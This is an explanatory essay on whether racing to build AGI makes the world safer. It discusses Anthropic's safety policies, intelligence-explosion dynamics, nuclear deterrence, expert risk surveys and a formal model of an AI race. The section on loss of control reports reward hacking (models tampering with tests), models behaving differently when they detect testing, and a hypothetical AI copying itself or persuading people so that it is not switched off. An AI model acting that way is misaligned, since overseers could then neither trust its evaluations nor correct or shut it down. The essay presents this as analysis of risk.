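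Publishing a framework makes a model safer only if it changes what the company does. The best example of such a change is Anthropic's work on classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. To make them hard to evade, Anthropic had to change its production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake, and get the same filters onto other companies' platforms. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something like the framework, because many busy teams had to cooperate. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers, but he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

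A leading company's influence on law follows a similar pattern. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all call for frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Williams and Freund think the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. But Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. No government has come close to requiring the most ambitious safeguards, or a pause when a company lacks them. A leading company's example therefore seems to spread easy precautions better than demanding ones.

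Last, a careful leader could help by giving up some of its lead to work on safety. To show that it would do this, a company would have to delay something valuable while it was ahead. Anthropic did so early on, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to release the first hugely popular chatbot. But Anthropic was a young company with few customers to disappoint, and it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026, but only after their own models had broken into other organizations' systems.

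### What each new company adds

Critics object that every company founded to make AGI safer has also added a competitor. OpenAI began competing for money and staff before it opened. Its founders planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told Brockman that this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the founding team large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised the team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

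By February 2016 Musk was writing in emails that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He urged his colleagues to create "a high sense of urgency" and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. American planners made the mistake of overestimating Soviet missiles in the 1950s, and they too thought they were being prudent. The emails are unusually clear evidence of a race, because they show people hurrying out of fear that someone else would build AGI first.

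Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that OpenAI, by its own figures, raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit. Musk had written that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". To keep up with Google, OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, eventually raising capital on the scale Musk had wanted.

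After Anthropic was founded in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023 and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Anyone who distrusts the existing leaders can repeat Altman's 2015 reasoning and start another lab. Even if each company sincerely believes it is the most careful, at most one can be right, and all of them add to the competition.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complains that the essay barely discusses incentives. The founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and Anthropic did not explain why they would resist or how its work would affect other laboratories. Anthropic did acknowledge that safety research on large models might accelerate dangerous technology, and said it generally did not publish research that made AI more capable, but it offered no way to tell whether these precautions had worked.

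Supporters can reply that Google would have built powerful AI anyway, and that Anthropic's founders were already working on it at OpenAI. On this view, a new company mostly moves people and money between labs, and speeds up AGI much less than its critics think.

The dispute comes down to whether a more careful leader is worth a shorter timetable. Let p be the chance that the new company leads when AGI arrives, r the risk of catastrophe if another company leads, and c the risk if the new company does. Let s be the further reduction in risk from its research and example, t the number of years by which it brings AGI forward, and h the extra risk from losing a year of preparation. The company makes the world safer if

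p × (r − c) + s > t × h

The figures below are invented. The supporter and the critic agree on the value of a year of preparation and the danger from other companies.

| Quantity | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the new company leads (p) | 30% | 15% |
| Risk if another company leads (r) | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if the new company leads (c) | 10% | 18% |
| Reduction from its research and example (s) | 1 point | 0.2 points |
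| Time by which it brings AGI forward (t) | 3 months | 18 months |
| Extra risk per year lost (h) | 2 points | 2 points |
| Effect of founding the company | Risk falls by 3.5 points | Risk rises by 2.5 points |

Founding the company would still reduce the risk by one point if the supporter accepted the critic's 18 months, and would leave the risk unchanged if the critic accepted the supporter's three months. In this example, the supporter's case depends most on how much safer the careful company would be, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate.

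Anthropic's essay describes three possibilities: making advanced AI safe could be easy, hard but achievable, or practically impossible. If it is easy, every company will probably succeed, and if it is impossible, they will all fail, so the gap between r and c is large only in the middle case. Anthropic says that in the impossible case its job would be to "sound the alarm" and help the world stop, but warns that this case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist.

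The other quantities are almost as hard to estimate. Nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI to see by how many months it sped up or delayed AGI. The value of an extra year depends on what governments and researchers would do with it. The chance that a company will lead is the easiest to guess, because investors try to estimate it, but the company with the best model changes several times a year.

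Someone could think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still want it to continue. Closing it now would not undo the extent to which it has already sped up the development of AGI, and many of its researchers would join its rivals.

### What happened to the promise to pause

The case for a careful leader depends on what the leader does when caution threatens its lead. The best-known promise about this was Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which would require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

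The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, made this exception much broader by letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

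Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. It also turned several commitments, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. It promised reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of its competitors, its board must approve the report.

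Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found its danger thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and companies release more powerful models before such trials finish. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly, and that RAND considers the highest level of security "currently not possible".

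Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Anthropic's president, gives another reason. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross thresholds within two years that would require a long pause under the old policy. Everyone who assessed the models knew how badly the company would be hurt if they found that a model had crossed one. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not yet dangerous.

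Version 3.0 still includes two promises to delay, both for a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will delay as needed to match those safeguards.

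Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a careful company was supposed to matter most. Anthropic can reasonably answer that pausing then would only let the competitor take the lead. But this means that a careful company, like a country following Amodei's rule, would have time to spend on safety only if it was well ahead.

Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic is defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by breaking an agreement, although both would be better off if they kept it. He thinks some companies near the front would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He does not believe that a policy like this one would make any frontier company pause alone for long. If he is right, the old promise was never likely to work in a close race.

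Critics mostly complained that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders saw it this way and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI laboratories, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and claimed he had been right to call it empty. Another reader, in the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked where he had said so beforehand.

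Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for changes, and the written exception supports him. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving a different impression. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because of what its employees said about the policy has good reason to feel misled.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. They still worry that Anthropic will mostly judge its own work, and that other companies will use its example to justify weakening their own promises. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, and in September Amodei called for the whole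 industry to slow down.

### Working for a company you think is dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended taking a job at such a company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was leaving a large funder of AI safety research to help shape Claude's character. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He took the job anyway, partly because one more person working on safety there could help even if the company did more harm than good overall.

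The classifiers are a good example of what such a person can do. Karnofsky says he aims for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", and he thinks small improvements are worth having even if they can't make the overall risk low. Someone who accepts this could work on safety at Anthropic while wishing that nobody was building AGI.

The same person may also help the company unintentionally. Safety work often makes a product more useful, and a respected researcher's presence can reassure recruits, investors and regulators. Employees with valuable shares have a reason to overestimate the good they do. They may also stay after their original reason for joining is gone, as most of the scientists at Los Alamos did.

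Musk had told OpenAI's other founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, writing in 2017 that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would be much more important than any individual. In November 2023, Sutskever joined the board members who fired Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to quit, and their collective power restored Altman as chief executive within days. Sutskever left six months later and started a competitor.

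## How long could a lead last, and what could it buy?

A careful company or a democratic country can do little with a lead of a few weeks, so Premise 3 requires a lasting one. Its most ambitious version requires what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the leader overrule even nuclear-armed rivals.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how advocates of racing expect AGI to produce this kind of advantage. Advocates argue that AGI could do most or all human work, including research. Large groups of AGI systems would speed up economic growth and invention, and their owner would use the resulting wealth and technology to gain military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the last step. They add that if the advantage is not decisive, the winner can't dominate the losers, at least if the losers act together, and the losers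 may catch up.

Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a decisive advantage. First, ASI must produce an extremely rapid jump in military power. If the increase were gradual, other countries could keep up by building their own systems, and they would have time to interfere once they saw where the project was heading. Second, ASI must be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy a few of the leader's cities can refuse its demands. They apply both conditions to ASI because a country might gain more from AGI by spreading it than by inventing it, as in Ding's theory.

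### How an intelligence explosion would widen a lead

An intelligence explosion is supposed to supply the rapid jump. Many models of it use one equation, in which A is the ability of the best AI system and k is a constant:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

If r is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each takes less time, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

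What happens to a lead depends on r. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, four months later. If ability doubles every four months, the leader always has twice the follower's ability. If it doubles every month, the four-month gap is four doublings, so the leader always has 16 times the follower's ability. If r is one half, ability grows as the square of time, and the leader would have 2.25 times the follower's ability after one year but only 1.07 times after ten.

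In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) warns that faster AI research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. But he doesn't expect the acceleration to continue forever. In the scenario he finds plausible, AI improves at a steady pace set by human researchers until it begins to take over the research. The pace then rises, settles at a much higher steady rate, and falls as the systems approach some limit.

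The table illustrates this with a simplified, invented example. In month 0, the leader's doubling time drops from four months to one month, and the follower's does the same four months later. Both systems stop improving at a score of 8,192.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Leader is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 5.7 times |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 16 times |
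| 12 | 8,192 | 512 | 16 times |
| 14 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 4 times |
| 16 | 8,192 | 8,192 | Level |

The leader holds its greatest advantage for eight months, then loses all of it over the next four. A higher limit would give the leader more time, as would a chip shortage that kept the follower from improving as fast as the leader had. An explosion can therefore turn a small lead into a large one without making it permanent.

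### How fast the loop could run

Ord's main contribution is to ask how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but better training for the next model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Improvement is continuous in the usual equation, so it has no generation time.

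In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which AI researchers speed up the computers they run on. If they took two years to double the computers' speed, they would then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Speed would become infinite within four years. But suppose each doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings would still take 45 months, and each later one would take three. After four years, the computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start.

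Ord proves a general version of this. Ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. A minimum generation time would make this impossible, however much each generation improves on the last, and Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, and even a constant speed-up could be dangerous.

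The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion would get very far. His 2025 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the hypothesis relies on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find and one slow step can hold up the rest of the process. Rendall and colleagues say this may be among the strongest skeptical arguments.

In the growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Their values for technology as a whole, 0.75 and 2.4, make r equal to −0.65, so progress would slow down. They still predict rapid growth because they expect the supply of computing power to keep rising. For better software alone to set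 off an explosion, r must be above 1, so λ must be larger than β. That would require ideas for improving AI to get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general.

Skeptics also cite chess, where programs have improved by a roughly steady amount each year on the Elo scale. Ord replies that Elo is logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same record looks exponential when plotted as odds. He concludes that there may be no fact about whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up until people agree on what to measure.

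### Has the explosion begun?

AI already does part of the work of building AI. Ord's examples include AI that finds better training methods, writes code for new systems, and runs experiments to improve a model. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages of an explosion are arguably visible, because coding agents have become so important in AI engineering.

These examples show that the loop exists but not that it can sustain itself. Companies are also spending more on chips and staff, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing. To separate AI's contribution from the effect of this spending, researchers would need to know how quickly each generation of AI produced the next with the same staff and chips. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report these generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

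Even good measurements might not show whether an intelligence explosion is under way. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economists' models would imply that it was heading for infinity. Ord shows that growth could continue in this pattern forever without reaching infinity. No one can tell from a short run of figures whether the acceleration will last, so a government that waited for proof of an explosion might get it only when the explosion was well advanced.

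*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that AI researchers' median answer on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct did not change between surveys in 2016 and 2023. But the 2023 survey, the latest, came before coding agents did much of the work in AI laboratories.

### How long leads have lasted

In ordinary competition, AI companies have rarely kept a clear lead for long. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was an exception. It led most comparisons of language models until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a year later. The next big advance spread faster. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and let anyone download it.

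National leads have lasted longer. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capabilities, reported in January 2026 that every model to set a new high since 2023 had been American. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps of four to 14 months. An American government could therefore have been ahead throughout this period even though no single American company was. A few months before that report, Epoch AI had found that models anyone can download were only about three months behind the best.

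Release dates can hide part of a lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have a strong reason to use its best model for research and keep it from customers. Outsiders might then think the race was closer than it was.

Leads in AI shrink in several ways:

- **Published research.** Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI used it to build GPT.
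- **Staff moves.** All eight of that paper's authors had left Google by the end of 2023, and several of them founded AI companies. Anthropic's founders likewise took what they had learned at OpenAI with them.
- **Imitation.** Distillation is one of the reasons Anthropic gives for Chinese laboratories being only months behind.
- **Theft.** In March 2024, American prosecutors accused a Google engineer of copying more than 500 confidential files on AI while secretly working for Chinese companies.

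A government-run project could stop publishing and restrict its staff, which would leave theft as the main threat to its lead. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A thief who copied a finished model would catch up in a day. But if the thief had too few chips to continue the research and the leader's systems doubled in ability every month, after four months they would be 16 times as capable as the stolen copy. Theft would do the most to end a lead if the intelligence explosion had already slowed, or if the stolen model was good enough for what the thief wanted to do.

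### Sixteen times better at what?

The significance of a 16-fold lead depends on what it measures. If it measures efficiency, the leader can run 16 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but this doesn't give it 16 times as many missiles or make each missile 16 times as accurate. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same lead would be a difference of four points, just as one chess player's lead over another is expressed as a difference in ratings.

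An AI system could even score infinity on some measures without giving anyone much power. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kinds of computer task in the test. It might still learn slowly or lack originality.

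Military power also depends on thresholds. A model slightly better than its rivals might find the one software flaw that opens an enemy's air-defense network, while a model 16 times better might find no way in because the enemy had disconnected the network. The size of the lead would not predict either result.

An army also needs factories, trained troops and thousands of small decisions before it can use new ideas. James Fearon develops this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He suggests that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to reorganize its defense industry, and that this reorganization depends more on the country's government than on its AI. The process resembles the slow spread of electricity through factories. In the example, the advantage is greatest for eight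 months, which is less time than most armed forces take to buy a major weapon.

Software is the main exception, because a leader could launch a cyberattack as soon as its AI had designed one, without first building a factory. If a lead of a few months can be decisive at all, cyberattacks are the most likely way.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The second condition concerns nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe two common fears. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers so the leader could destroy them all at once, or it might design a missile defense that nothing could get through. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a third possibility, a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems.

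Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat all of these. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before 1945, a country so much weaker than its enemies would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares a war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome.

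An attacker could end this situation with a first strike only by destroying or disabling nearly everything at once, including submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stores of warheads. If a country had 200 warheads in separate places and an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all would be only 13%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. Nobody could rehearse the attack in the real world, so a leader would have to trust an AI system's estimate of the chance of success.

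The defender could make the attack harder still:

- **Hiding.** It could build decoys and choose routes at random, since AI can't predict a coin toss that nobody has made yet. If AI made the oceans transparent, ballistic missile submarines could move to large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.
- **Avoiding missile defenses.** It could use missiles that change course in flight, nuclear torpedoes, or small bombs smuggled into the enemy's cities in advance. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses.
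- **Protecting communications.** It could disconnect command systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash generals or national leaders. But he argues that if advocates may imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, the case for racing also fails, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. Defending premise 3 by imagining an almost omnipotent AI therefore makes premise 4 much harder to believe.

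His argument is more convincing about physical attacks than about cyberattacks. The 13% figure assumes that each warhead survives or fails separately. One hidden flaw in a shared command system could disable hundreds of them at once, and the defender might not discover it until it tried to retaliate. The argument also depends on timing. Submarines and printed codes already exist, but a country would need years to build a new kind of torpedo or move its submarines to a lake. If a leader's AI improved a thousandfold in ten months, defenses that a rival had not already built would come too late. Fearon grants that the speed of such countermeasures would depend on politics and organization, and that rushing to restore deterrence would also be dangerous.

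Rendall and colleagues report a more basic doubt about whether anyone can answer the question. They suggest that people speculating about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. If so, nobody can rule out a decisive advantage, but no government would have a sound basis for planning on one.

### Gaining or losing power without domination

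Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A leader in AGI that could not coerce China or Russia might still dominate many countries that have neither a bomb nor an ally with one. Fearon expects that the first countries to use AGI well in battle will gain an advantage similar to the one drones gave Azerbaijan when it conquered Nagorno-Karabakh. Such an advantage can decide a regional war without changing who rules the great powers.

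*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), divides AI's effects on national power into three areas: deterrence and the use of force, the resources that support a country's power, and the country's ability to understand and adapt to change. A country could gain in one area and lose in another. For example, its economy might grow quickly while its government failed to cope with the resulting unemployment.

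*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Premise 3 considers only the gains, but Fearon's chapter suggests one way a leader could lose. He worries less about war between great powers than about AGI that helps small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroys public trust. A country that built AGI first and then let it leak would give these abilities to its enemies. An open society with large cities might suffer more from such weapons and propaganda than a closed one.

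A leader that avoided these losses would keep its advantage only until another country finished its own AGI. To keep it longer, the leader would have to stop other countries from finishing. In the invented example, the follower catches up in month 16 if nobody stops it. The leader could cut off the follower's chip supply, sabotage its data centers or threaten it with force, but only if it were willing to. The United States was not willing to attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, which ended after four years.

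Rivals can foresee this. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) warns that major powers "will not sit idly by" if they think an adversary is developing a technology that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Their best chance of stopping the leader would be before it became strong enough to prevent them.

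## Does competition make developers accept more risk?

Premise 5 is that trying to be first does not add more danger than it removes. A race adds the danger that a frightened rival will attack, and developers may also skip precautions because they are afraid of losing. In two formal models of an AI race, developers give up much of their caution when precautions take time and second place is worth little. Real developers have not behaved quite so badly, since OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026 while competing with each other.

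### How people could lose control

Engineers shape an AI model's aims indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, they reward a model for results that stand in for what they want, and a capable model may earn the reward in a way they did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that even when a model behaves well, its trainers mostly don't know why, because many different aims would produce the same behavior in training. Some of those aims could lead to very different behavior once people use the model. Testing can miss this, since frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes act differently when they do.

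People could correct a weak AI system that had the wrong aims, but a superintelligent one might prevent them. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running, because more resources would help it achieve almost any aim and being switched off would stop it achieving most of them. It would not need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill is in the way of a planned hydroelectric project.

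Researchers dispute most of this. Some think a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and act on it, while others doubt it would do either. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat. Since then, researchers have found models knowingly breaking rules to earn rewards. This is good evidence that training can produce unwanted aims, but weaker evidence that nobody could stop a system with them.

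Max Tegmark (2024) is much more certain. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, written the day after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, he called the plan "a suicide race". He expected AGI to set off an intelligence explosion. He argued that nobody can reliably control such a system and that developers in a race would have no chance to learn how. Instead of AGI, he wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science and defense.

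Tegmark cited a 2023 statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to support his claim that the world's leading experts agreed with him about control. The statement says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so someone who put that risk at 5% could sign it.

### What surveyed researchers expect

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the average as 16.2%, higher than the median because some respondents gave very high figures. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending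 on the wording of the question.

The median had doubled to 10% by December 2024, when AI Impacts collected the answers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, and about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. Only about one in ten invitees replied. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. The answers predate the incidents of 2026.

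Other estimates differ partly because they concern different events. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted any loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cause that much damage. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. It also cites an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century.

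Some prominent people in the field give higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

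None of these figures shows how much of the risk comes from racing, which is what premise 5 depends on. Suppose the risk is 10% with a race. Racing adds little if the risk would be 9% without one, but it accounts for most of the risk if the figure would be 2%.

Two other surveys address the question a little more directly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey supported by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, most of the national security professionals thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly four in ten wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Nearly half still expected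 AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, possibly the same one, favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

### A race in which caution costs speed

To work out how racing itself could add risk, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

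c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The subtraction in the score is the most important assumption, because it means every precaution slows a team down. How much that matters depends on the maximum μ. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can overtake the leader by skipping a few precautions, but if μ is 10, precautions rarely affect who wins.

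Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. So the second team will try to overtake if

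s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

To stay ahead, the leader must therefore cut its safety to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. It has no reason to cut further, because that would only endanger its own project. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

In an example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team could beat a leader with a safety level of 0.6 by choosing a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while the leader's victory would be worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). So the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4, where overtaking and giving up are each worth 0.2 to the second team. Both teams know the leader will win, yet the chance of disaster is 60%. If the second team could have promised not to overtake, the leader would have chosen complete safety, and both teams would have been better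 off.

At an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises to 80%. At an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. The second case sounds odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, when μ is 1:

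| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the danger because it makes winning more valuable relative to letting a rival succeed. Having more teams makes close races more likely. When all capabilities are known, the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. That is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When enmity is 1, the winner's average safety level is the same fraction.

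Extra teams matter for a different reason when nobody knows anything. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, it raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(e × n)

unless this exceeds 1, in which case every team is completely safe. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster, so each has less reason to be careful.

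More information is dangerous because it lets a team be more certain that cutting safety will help it win. A small cut only slightly improves the odds of a team that knows nothing about the others, but a team that knows it is just behind can be sure of overtaking the leader unless the leader cuts safety too. When teams know only their own capability x, they choose a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), where n is the number of teams and e measures how much each team minds another winning. Weak teams therefore take the most risks. A weak team will probably lose anyway, and its lack of precautions does harm only if it wins.

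There are exceptions. In the table, when enmity is 0.5, making every team's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

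Belfield wants governments to find out whether a rival is really racing. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives them little reason not to, even though its result about information seems to contradict this advice, because it assumes that the teams are already in a race and that everything they learn is true. American planners in the late 1950s were competing with a Soviet missile force that hardly existed, so better information would have shown them they could slow down.

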